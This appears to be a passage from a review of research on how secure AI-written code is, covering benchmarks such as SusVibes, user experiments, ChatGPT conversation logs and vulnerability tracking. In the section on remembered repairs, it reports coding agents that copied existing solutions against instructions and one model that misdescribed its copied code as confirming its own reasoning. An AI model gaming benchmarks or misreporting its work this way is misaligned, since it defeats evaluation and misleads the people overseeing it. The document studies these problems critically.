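Chen and colleagues print one repair task with its tests. A function in Go measures how quickly a server replies by running the command `ping`. The flawed version inserts the server's name into a line of text and gives that line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands:

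```go
// Unsafe: a shell interprets the whole line, including the name
line := fmt.Sprintf("ping -c '%d' '%s'", count, host)
exec.Command("bash", "-c", line)

// Safe: ping receives the name directly, without a shell
exec.Command("ping", "-c", strconv.Itoa(count), host)
```

The unsafe version already puts the name in single quotation marks, which make the shell treat most special characters as ordinary text. The security test's attacks with semicolons therefore fail even against the unrepaired function, and a tester who had tried only those would have approved the flawed code. To succeed, an attacker has to end the quoted text early with another single quotation mark, much as in the SQL example.

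A model could also keep the shell and ban certain characters. That would stop the demonstration, but it would protect the program only if the list of banned characters was complete. Without a shell, no such list is necessary. (Even then, `ping` may treat a name that starts with a hyphen as one of its options, a milder problem that attacks on the shell don't reveal.)

The functional tests for this task are weak too. They check that `ping` ran and that the reported time is plausible, but they allow errors and accept a time of zero. A faulty repair that ran `ping` and always reported zero would pass. One test also requires an Alibaba server to reply within 10 milliseconds, so a correct repair could fail because of where the testing computer is.

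Scoring errors can also let a bad patch through. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) re-examined answers that had passed in the Agent Security League, a ranking of coding agents by the security company Endor Labs. In a task from the image library Pillow, the scoring program allowed up to three failed tests without checking which tests had failed. An agent's patch passed with two failures, one of which was the security test.

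The opposite error is rejecting a safe patch. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns that a security test may fail a program that is safe but behaves differently from the reference. This is a particular risk with tests that maintainers wrote for their own repair, which may check how that repair works instead of whether the attack fails.

Maintainers' decisions provide another check. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 code bases as part of an AI-assisted project. Maintainers have merged 466 fixes, and another 213 are awaiting a decision. Maintainers know their code better than any outside tester, so a merged fix is good evidence that the change is useful. The fix may still be incomplete, because maintainers can miss flaws in a fix just as they missed them in the original code.

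### What warnings and explanations add

A developer who wants a model to repair its own code can give it a scanner's warning. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) compared giving the model the raw CodeQL warning, which names the weakness and its location, with giving it a version that GPT-4o had expanded to explain the problem and list steps for fixing it.

Raw warnings improved security for every model. GPT-4o benefited most from feedback, which cut the rate of the targeted weakness by 7.3%, 15.7% and 8.7% on three sets of tasks. Explanations improved security further on two of the three sets, mainly for models that follow instructions well. On the third set, whose tasks come from real projects and can involve several weaknesses, explanations were not consistently better than raw warnings.

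When each model wrote its own explanation of CodeQL's warning before making the repair, instead of receiving one from a stronger model, the rate of the targeted weakness still fell on average, though less reliably for small models. A precise warning therefore seems to provide most of the information a good model needs to make the repair.

Yan and colleagues also had models write hints about likely weaknesses before writing code. The hints reduced insecure code by 12.4% for GPT-4o but by only 1.9% on average, and some small models got slightly worse. They worked best when they named the right weakness and explained how it could arise in that task.

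CodeQL both gave the warnings and measured the results, so these figures show how often the models produced code that passed CodeQL's checks. In the comparison with human reviewers described earlier, CodeQL missed about two-thirds of vulnerable programs. A model could also remove a warning by deleting the feature that caused it, as happened with PromSec, and the measured rate of weaknesses would still fall.

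### Rebuilding features that once had a flaw

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in which an agent adds a feature to a real Python project. Human programmers had once written each feature with a vulnerability and repaired it later. The researchers started with over 20,000 such repairs and built each task as follows:

1. They chose a repair that also changed the project's tests, since the new tests could probably detect the vulnerability.
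2. They went back to the version just before the repair and had an AI agent remove the vulnerable feature.
3. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. It worked from the vulnerable version, so the request couldn't give away the repair.
4. A further agent compared the request with the repaired code line by line. If the repaired code did something that the request didn't call for, the process started again with more code removed.

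The researchers then ran the tests on three versions of the project and kept a task only if it produced this pattern:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | Fail | Fail |
| Original, vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Maintainers' repair | Pass | Pass |

People also checked every security test and rewrote those that depended too closely on the maintainers' solution.

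The projects have 236,000 lines of code on average, and the reference solution for a task changes 175 lines, compared with about 10 in CWEval. A typical task has 67 functional tests but only three or four security tests, all for the vulnerability the project once had. An agent could therefore pass even if its code has a different security flaw.

One task shows what a single-function test would miss. The agent had to write Django's password-checking function. If an account has no usable password, the secure version does some extra work so that the check takes about as long as usual. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a version that returned immediately in that case. The result it returned was correct, but an attacker could measure the response time and work out which usernames exist. To see why timing matters, the agent had to understand how the rest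 of the login process uses the function.

With this combination of agent and model, 57.0% of the solutions worked, but only 11.8% both worked and passed the security tests, so about 79% of the working solutions were insecure. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced far fewer working solutions, but on the tasks that all four models solved, it had the highest share of secure solutions (30.4%, compared with 18.3% for Claude). That comparison is weak because Gemini solved at most 37 tasks with any one agent.

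Hints helped less than in the single-function tests. Naming the exact weakness to avoid raised the joint pass rate from 11.8% to 15.1%, a gain of about six tasks. When the agent chose the likely weaknesses from a list, the rate was 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. It selected about seven per task and still often missed the right one. Even when given the right weakness, the agent had to find where in a large project it could occur.

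Training may be more effective. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained models to plan for security and test their work, which improved their results on both SusVibes and BaxBench. Their results also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a general test of programming in real projects, so the security training didn't weaken their general programming ability. On SusVibes, the trained model had a smaller functionality-security gap than GPT-5.6 Sol, though a small gap can also result from fewer working solutions.

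Other tests inside real projects cover different languages and kinds of work. SecRepoBench has 318 tasks in which a model completes missing code in C and C++ projects, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). SecureVibeBench, like SusVibes, tests agents. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, reports that even the best agent on SecureVibeBench produced few solutions that were both correct and secure.

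### Four newer models on the same tasks

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov's *Capability Without Security* tested two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 SusVibes tasks. It also included CyberSecEval, which uses shorter pieces of code. Kabanov used to manage AI safety and security for Google's cloud business, according to IT Ops Query's *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps*, and now runs the research organization The Weather Report. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding software vulnerabilities, initiated and funded the study. Checkmarx's *Capability Isn’t Enough. Security Matters* states that Kabanov's organization controlled the design and conclusions.

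The models' solutions worked in 83% to 95% of cases, and 24% to 36% also avoided the intended flaw. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* adds that 65% to 75% of the working solutions contained the flaw. These figures are slightly inconsistent. If 36% of a model's solutions were both working and secure, at most 62% of its working solutions were insecure, even at the highest working rate of 95%. Checkmarx's other page describes the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, which fits the 65% to 75% better. On either reading, most of the working code had the flaw.

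The gap can widen even while working programs become more likely to be secure. It grew from 38 to 63 percentage points in one generation of Claude models, and Checkmarx argues from this that AI-written code is becoming less safe. But in the original SusVibes experiments, 78% to 86% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were insecure, depending on the agent, compared with 65% to 75% for the newer models on a slightly different set of tasks. Checkmarx does have a point about the total amount of insecure code. Developers would probably have rejected many of the older models' insecure programs because they didn't work, and that now happens much less often.

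A one-line request to follow good security practice improved the results by only 1 to 8 points. Having the model list possible threats before it wrote the code raised the share of secure, working solutions to 43–49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. In the original experiments, a similar planning step improved Claude 4 Sonnet's results by less than three points, so newer models may make better use of such a step.

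It is unclear how much computation these steps require. Checkmarx reports that threat planning uses about 2 times the tokens of writing the code alone, and 2.5 times with the review added, while Lagonsin puts the extra checks at four to five times the computation. In a small check, setting the models to their highest reasoning effort didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

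All of these rates probably overstate the risk in everyday programming. The tasks come from features that people had already built insecurely, often because the insecure way was the obvious one. Checkmarx accepts that the rate is likely lower for ordinary code.

### Known flaws and remembered repairs

Many of the flaws that the models reproduced were already public before the models were trained. One was a path traversal vulnerability in the Python web framework Starlette (CVE-2023-29159), which an agent recreated in 2026. Checkmarx concludes that the models' training data very probably included the repairs, but the models did not apply them.

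The dates alone don't support that conclusion, because they show only that a model could have learned about a repair, not that it did. The training data may also contain many copies of the vulnerable version, just as it contains many references to outdated libraries. And the model is asked for a feature without being told about the old vulnerability, so it would have to make the connection itself.

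The models' own plans provide stronger evidence. In several failures that Kabanov examined, the model had named the necessary defence in its list of threats and then left it out of the code. Neither Checkmarx nor Lagonsin reports how common this was. In Deng and colleagues' experiments with coding agents, the agent had acknowledged the risk in 90 (20.7%) of the 434 runs that produced a vulnerability. In the other runs, the agent may have been unaware of the risk or may not have mentioned it. Failing to act on a recognized risk is therefore a problem, but it doesn't clearly explain most of the insecure code.

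Models sometimes reproduce a repair they have memorized. Compagna reviewed the Agent Security League, which uses SusVibes tasks, and confirmed 182 cases in which an agent had recovered an existing solution, contrary to its instructions. In 137 of them, the model had apparently memorized the solution. One patch for Plone, a system for managing websites, included comments and security rules that were in the maintainers' repair but not in the task.

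In six other cases, the agent found a finished copy on the test computer. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, copied a function character for character from an installed version of the library it was supposed to be repairing, then said the copy confirmed its own reasoning, though its earlier work contained no such reasoning. Most of the remaining cases involved the project's history or the web. *SecureVibe* reports the same problem and had to forbid agents from retrieving code online with git, the program that records a project's history.

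After Endor Labs corrected for copying and scoring errors, the share of secure, working solutions from Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. A remembered repair may still be useful to a developer, but a new feature has no published repair to remember. The corrected scores probably still include some recall, because the clearest signs of it were long copied comments and unusual wording, and a model that remembered a repair but expressed it differently would be much harder to catch.

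The corrections may help explain why Endor Labs' results are lower than Kabanov's. For the same four models, Endor Labs' revised scores range from 14.5% to 24.0%, compared with Kabanov's 24% to 36%. The two also used different coding tools for some tests.

### Scoring the tools along with the model

An agent's score depends on the software around the model, which controls what the model sees, which commands it can run and how long it can work. Endor Labs ran several models in more than one coding tool. The table combines the revised scores with later results from Compagna's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026). The last column is derived from the two before it.

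| Model | Tool | Works | Works and is secure | Working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cursor | 75.4% | 20.7% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cursor | 72.6% | 29.0% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 59.8% | 19.0% | 68% |
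| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Endor Labs overstates the GPT-5.5 results when it concludes that the tool shapes the outcome more than the model does. GPT-5.5 produced many more working solutions in Cursor than in Codex, but the numbers that were also secure differed by only about three tasks. A working solution from Codex was more likely to be secure than one from Cursor. The tool mattered more for Claude Fable 5, whose joint pass rate was 10 points higher in Cursor than in Claude Code. However, the Claude Code run also had a record number of timeouts, which count as failures even though they don't measure the model's knowledge of security.

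In KAUGE, too, access to files and a shell raised scores without any change to the model. These scores combine the model's security knowledge with the tool's ability to search a project, run tests and finish on time. A company choosing a coding assistant may want such a combined score, but it makes it harder for a researcher to tell why a model doesn't apply what it knows.

Chance also affects these scores, because each agent gets only one attempt at each SusVibes task. Deng and colleagues repeated every combination of vulnerability and set-up three times under identical conditions, and the results varied in 22% of the combinations. Averaging over nearly 200 tasks reduces the effect of chance, but a difference of a few tasks between two agents is still weak evidence that one is better.

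The newest results are better than those from early 2026. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led the ranking in September 2026, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Each Fable 5.1 solution that passed the security tests cost about $10 to generate. Haynes estimates that human review of the whole run would cost about $7,800, because nobody can pick out the secure patches without reading all of them. Endor Labs sells security software and has an interest in this argument, but most of Fable 5.1's working patches did fail the security tests. Outside a benchmark, a developer usually has no such tests and has to find the flaw by reading the patch.

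## Developers who use the advice, and generated code found in use

Developers can correct a model's insecure patch or ignore its good advice, so the model's test scores alone don't determine how secure the finished software is. Experiments show what developers do with a model's answers on small tasks. Conversation logs and public vulnerability records cover real use, but in much less detail.

### Two experiments from 2023

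The two best-known experiments appeared at security conferences in 2023. They used early versions of Codex, which was then an OpenAI code-completion model, not a coding agent.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours to write several short programs. They randomly chose 33 to have an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of each group whose answer contained no security mistakes.

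| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to an SQL database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the SQL task, the assistant often wrote code that pasted the values into the query. On the folder task, its code usually checked only that a path began with the folder's name, which doesn't prevent path traversal.

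On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. On the folder task, assistant users who wrote insecure answers gave the assistant an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure ones. The 1.5 average comes from very few ratings, because only four people with the assistant solved that task securely.

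The main result is also less certain than later papers suggest. The control group had 14 people, so each one counts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for participants' experience, the difference in security just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). They also write that 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, significantly less than the 36% with the assistant. But the control group's figure in their results table is 21%, which would not be significantly different from 36%.

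*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. In this study, 58 students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and half of them had an assistant that suggested short pieces of code as they typed. Three researchers then read all the programs without knowing which group had written them.

Sandoval and colleagues set 10% as the largest increase in severe bugs per line they would tolerate, and tested whether the assistant stayed below it. The results supported this for functions that compiled, but fell just short of statistical significance for functions that also passed their tests. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) misreports the 10% limit as a finding of 10% more bugs. The assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line on average, though slightly more per function (2.21 compared with 2.09).

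In the assisted group, the students themselves wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs. The assistant's suggestions were therefore about as buggy as the students' own code, which helps explain why the assistant made so little difference.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Four of the five tasks set by Perry and colleagues required choosing a safe library or method, and one bad suggestion could make the whole answer insecure. The shopping list task required many small memory checks, which both the students and Codex often left out. Perry and colleagues' C task didn't show clear harm either.

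The assistants also worked differently. Perry and colleagues' participants wrote requests in a separate window and could copy whole answers, while Sandoval and colleagues limited each suggestion to 64 tokens, which may have made suggestions easier to check. A weaker model probably doesn't explain the worse result in Perry and colleagues' study, because the students in Sandoval and colleagues' study had the less powerful version of Codex.

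### Experiments with later assistants

More recent experiments have found neither the harm that Perry and colleagues reported nor a clear overall benefit. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing website. Each completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other used OAuth, which lets a program read someone's Gmail without knowing the password.

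With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the OAuth program to work, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could present a certificate for a different server.

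Because everyone failed, the overall result can't show whether Copilot made the code safer or more dangerous. The standard was also strict, since a connection program failed if it didn't specify a recent version of the encryption protocol, even though the default version may be safe. Of the 22 programs written with Copilot, 18 failed this check, compared with 19 of the 22 written without it.

Mousavi and colleagues also saw what the developers asked Copilot. All the developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two deliberately raised it. One asked for a security review of a working OAuth program. Copilot recommended storing credentials in encrypted files or a secure vault, which could have fixed one of the program's flaws, but the developer finished the task without making the change.

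The other developer told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked it to check the code again, Copilot fixed the problem. In both cases, Copilot could give the right advice, but the result depended on whether the developer followed up.

The researchers later added a request for a security review to the 38 conversations they still had. Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases but added the missing server-name check in only 42%. It never mentioned three of the protections missing from the OAuth programs. If more developers had asked for a review, it would have helped with only some of the flaws.

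The developers were overconfident whether or not they had used Copilot. They agreed that their solution was secure in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. Perry and colleagues' finding that an assistant increases confidence therefore doesn't hold in every setting. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake overconfidence that developers already had for an effect of the assistant.

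*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 159 freelance developers. Each had two days to build part of a small website in Python, with user accounts and a list of links. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working programs for five vulnerabilities.

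| Vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Programs written without AI avoided an average of 1.81 of the five vulnerabilities, compared with 2.07 for those written with free Gemini and 2.26 for those written with paid Gemini. These differences weren't statistically significant. But password storage was much better with Gemini, and chance is unlikely to explain that improvement. Gemini made almost no difference to protection against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user didn't intend.

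Programming experience was a better predictor of the total score. About five more years of experience was associated with 23% higher odds of avoiding a vulnerability, according to the main table, though one passage gives the figure as 43%. Developers who reported security experience didn't do better than the others.

Jost and colleagues saw the finished programs but not the prompts, so they can't tell whether Gemini recommended the better password storage or a developer asked for it. They also scored only programs that worked, which left 50 of 53 in the paid group and 41 of 53 in the free one. If this excluded weaker developers more often from one group than the other, the comparison could be misleading.

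Neither experiment used a current model or a coding agent, so both are better evidence about how developers behave than about how much insecure code an assistant would cause today.

That behaviour may also change as developers get used to the tools. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them code with AI assistants. Some had learned to program before such tools were common, while others had used them throughout their careers. The study can suggest how habits form, but it had no control group, so it can't show that the assistants caused them.

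### Code from real conversations

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied code that ChatGPT wrote for ordinary users rather than for people in an experiment, who know that someone will check their work. The code comes from conversations in WildChat, a public collection whose creators offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record anonymized chats. The collection covers April 2023 to May 2024, and about three-quarters of the conversations with code involved versions of GPT-3.5.

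The researchers selected the 82,843 conversations in which ChatGPT had written a block of code. They then used OpenGrep, a static analysis program, to check code in six languages against 648 security rules. The table shows some of the results.

| What the rules looked for | Examined | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hashing or encryption | 264 conversations | 54 (about 20%) |
| SQL injection | 970 conversations | 61 (about 6%) |
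| Predictable random numbers used for security | 3,032 conversations | 17 (about 0.6%) |
| Unsafe loading of saved data in Java | 273 programs | 30 (11%) |
| Risky memory functions in C and C++ | C and C++ programs | 581 (about 15%) |

(The paper gives 3.93% for SQL injection, apparently because it divides by a different total.)

Some of these findings are more serious than others. MD5, an outdated hash function, accounts for most of the hashing results in Python, but only two pieces of code triggered the rule about using it for passwords. MD5 can be harmless in other uses, such as finding duplicate files. The C and C++ rules flag functions that can overflow memory, which are dangerous only if the program doesn't limit the input. But all 30 Java programs lacked the checks they needed, and ChatGPT didn't mention the danger in any of those conversations.

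OpenGrep flagged 1,562 conversations, which is 1.9% of all conversations with code, or 3.2% of the 48,391 that the paper uses as its total in one passage. Both figures are far below the failure rates in security benchmarks, partly because many of these requests had nothing to do with security, and probably also because OpenGrep missed some flaws.

Users rarely asked about security. A language model sorted the opening requests of the English conversations by purpose, classifying 21 as being about secure coding and 8,017 as being about fixing bugs. In the 1,214 English conversations with flagged code, it found six later requests about secure coding. The model may have missed questions that mentioned security only in passing, but the difference is too large for that to explain it.

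Users also seldom noticed when ChatGPT invented a package. In the English conversations the researchers read, nobody suspected that the package might not exist. People usually kept asking about the resulting error messages, and ChatGPT didn't suggest the real cause.

For the rewording test, the researchers took 1,126 requests that had originally led to flagged code and gave them to five newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Each model received the request in four forms:

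- the original request
- the request with an instruction to act as a security researcher
- the request with a warning that the code had a security issue
- the request with OpenGrep's findings on the original code

Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that adding OpenGrep's findings worked best, because it gave the lowest risk scores for most models. But their score is the average severity of the flaws found:

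$$\text{NSRS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

Here n is the number of flaws and w<sub>i</sub> is 5 for a severe flaw, 3 for a medium one and 1 for a minor one. Code with one severe flaw scores 5. Adding four minor flaws would lower the score to 1.8, although the code would be worse. The score therefore can't show whether rewording a request produced fewer insecure programs.

The statistical tests also give little support for that conclusion. Results from the security researcher prompt differed significantly from those from both the original request and the request with OpenGrep's findings, but the results from those two requests didn't differ significantly from each other. Some models refused certain requests, so the comparisons don't all cover the same programs.

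### Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

WildChat doesn't show whether anyone used the code, but public software projects come closer to real use. Mousavi and colleagues report that Fu and colleagues found security weaknesses in about 30% of the AI-generated code samples they examined from GitHub projects. Such weaknesses may never cause harm, so another approach starts with published vulnerabilities and works backwards.

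Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* does this for vulnerabilities published since May 2025. Its Vibe Security Radar methodology page describes the process, which has four main stages:

1. The system collects advisories from public databases, including GitHub's and the NVD, and looks for the commit (a recorded set of changes) that repaired each vulnerability.
2. It uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commits that introduced the faulty code.
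3. It searches those commits for traces of 40 AI coding tools, such as a tool's name in the list of co-authors or a bot's email address.
4. A language model reads the repair to work out what was wrong, then judges whether the AI-marked commit actually caused the vulnerability.

The last stage matters because a commit can touch the faulty file without causing the flaw, but it also makes the count depend partly on a model's judgement. The methodology page names Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the judge and warns that it may misclassify borderline cases. Recent entries on the main page list GPT-5.4 as the verifier instead.

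By March 24, 2026, the Radar had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code and rated 43 of them high or critical. They include a flaw in the video program MyTube that let an outsider become an administrator. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

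These numbers don't show how often AI-written code is vulnerable, because nobody knows how much of it the projects contain. If the amount of AI-written code had also grown sixfold between January and March, the rate of vulnerabilities would have stayed about the same. Comparing AI with human programmers would also require knowing how much code the humans wrote and how many vulnerabilities they caused.

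Dividing 78 by the 46,831 advisories that the Radar scanned doesn't give a reliable rate, because only 24% of those advisories had a fix to trace and many AI tools leave no mark in the commit. Hanqing Zhao, one of the project's researchers, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count is a lower bound, not a ratio. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them because most traces of AI had disappeared.

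One project can also greatly affect the total. Five of the ten most recent entries on the Radar's page in March involved OpenClaw. Eight of the ten involved Claude Code, but this doesn't show that it is the least secure tool, since it may be more popular or leave clearer traces.

A rising count can also mean that people are finding more old flaws. In June 2026, 21 organizations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, over 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. That surge began in April, so it can't explain the rise in the Radar's count up to March, but it would make later counts harder to interpret.

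### From an answer to a deployed fix

Each of these studies covers only part of the process from a model's security advice to a fix in deployed software.

| Study | Question and answer | Developer's final code | Harm in published software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Code suggestions only | Yes | No |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
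| Jost and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Georgia Tech SSLab | No | Yes | Published vulnerabilities, not actual attacks |

Random assignment lets the experiments isolate the effect of an assistant, at least on tasks that take a few hours. The Radar covers flaws serious enough to need an advisory, but its data don't show whether the developer asked about security or ignored a warning in the model's answer. They also leave out the successes, because a vulnerability that good advice prevented never gets an advisory.
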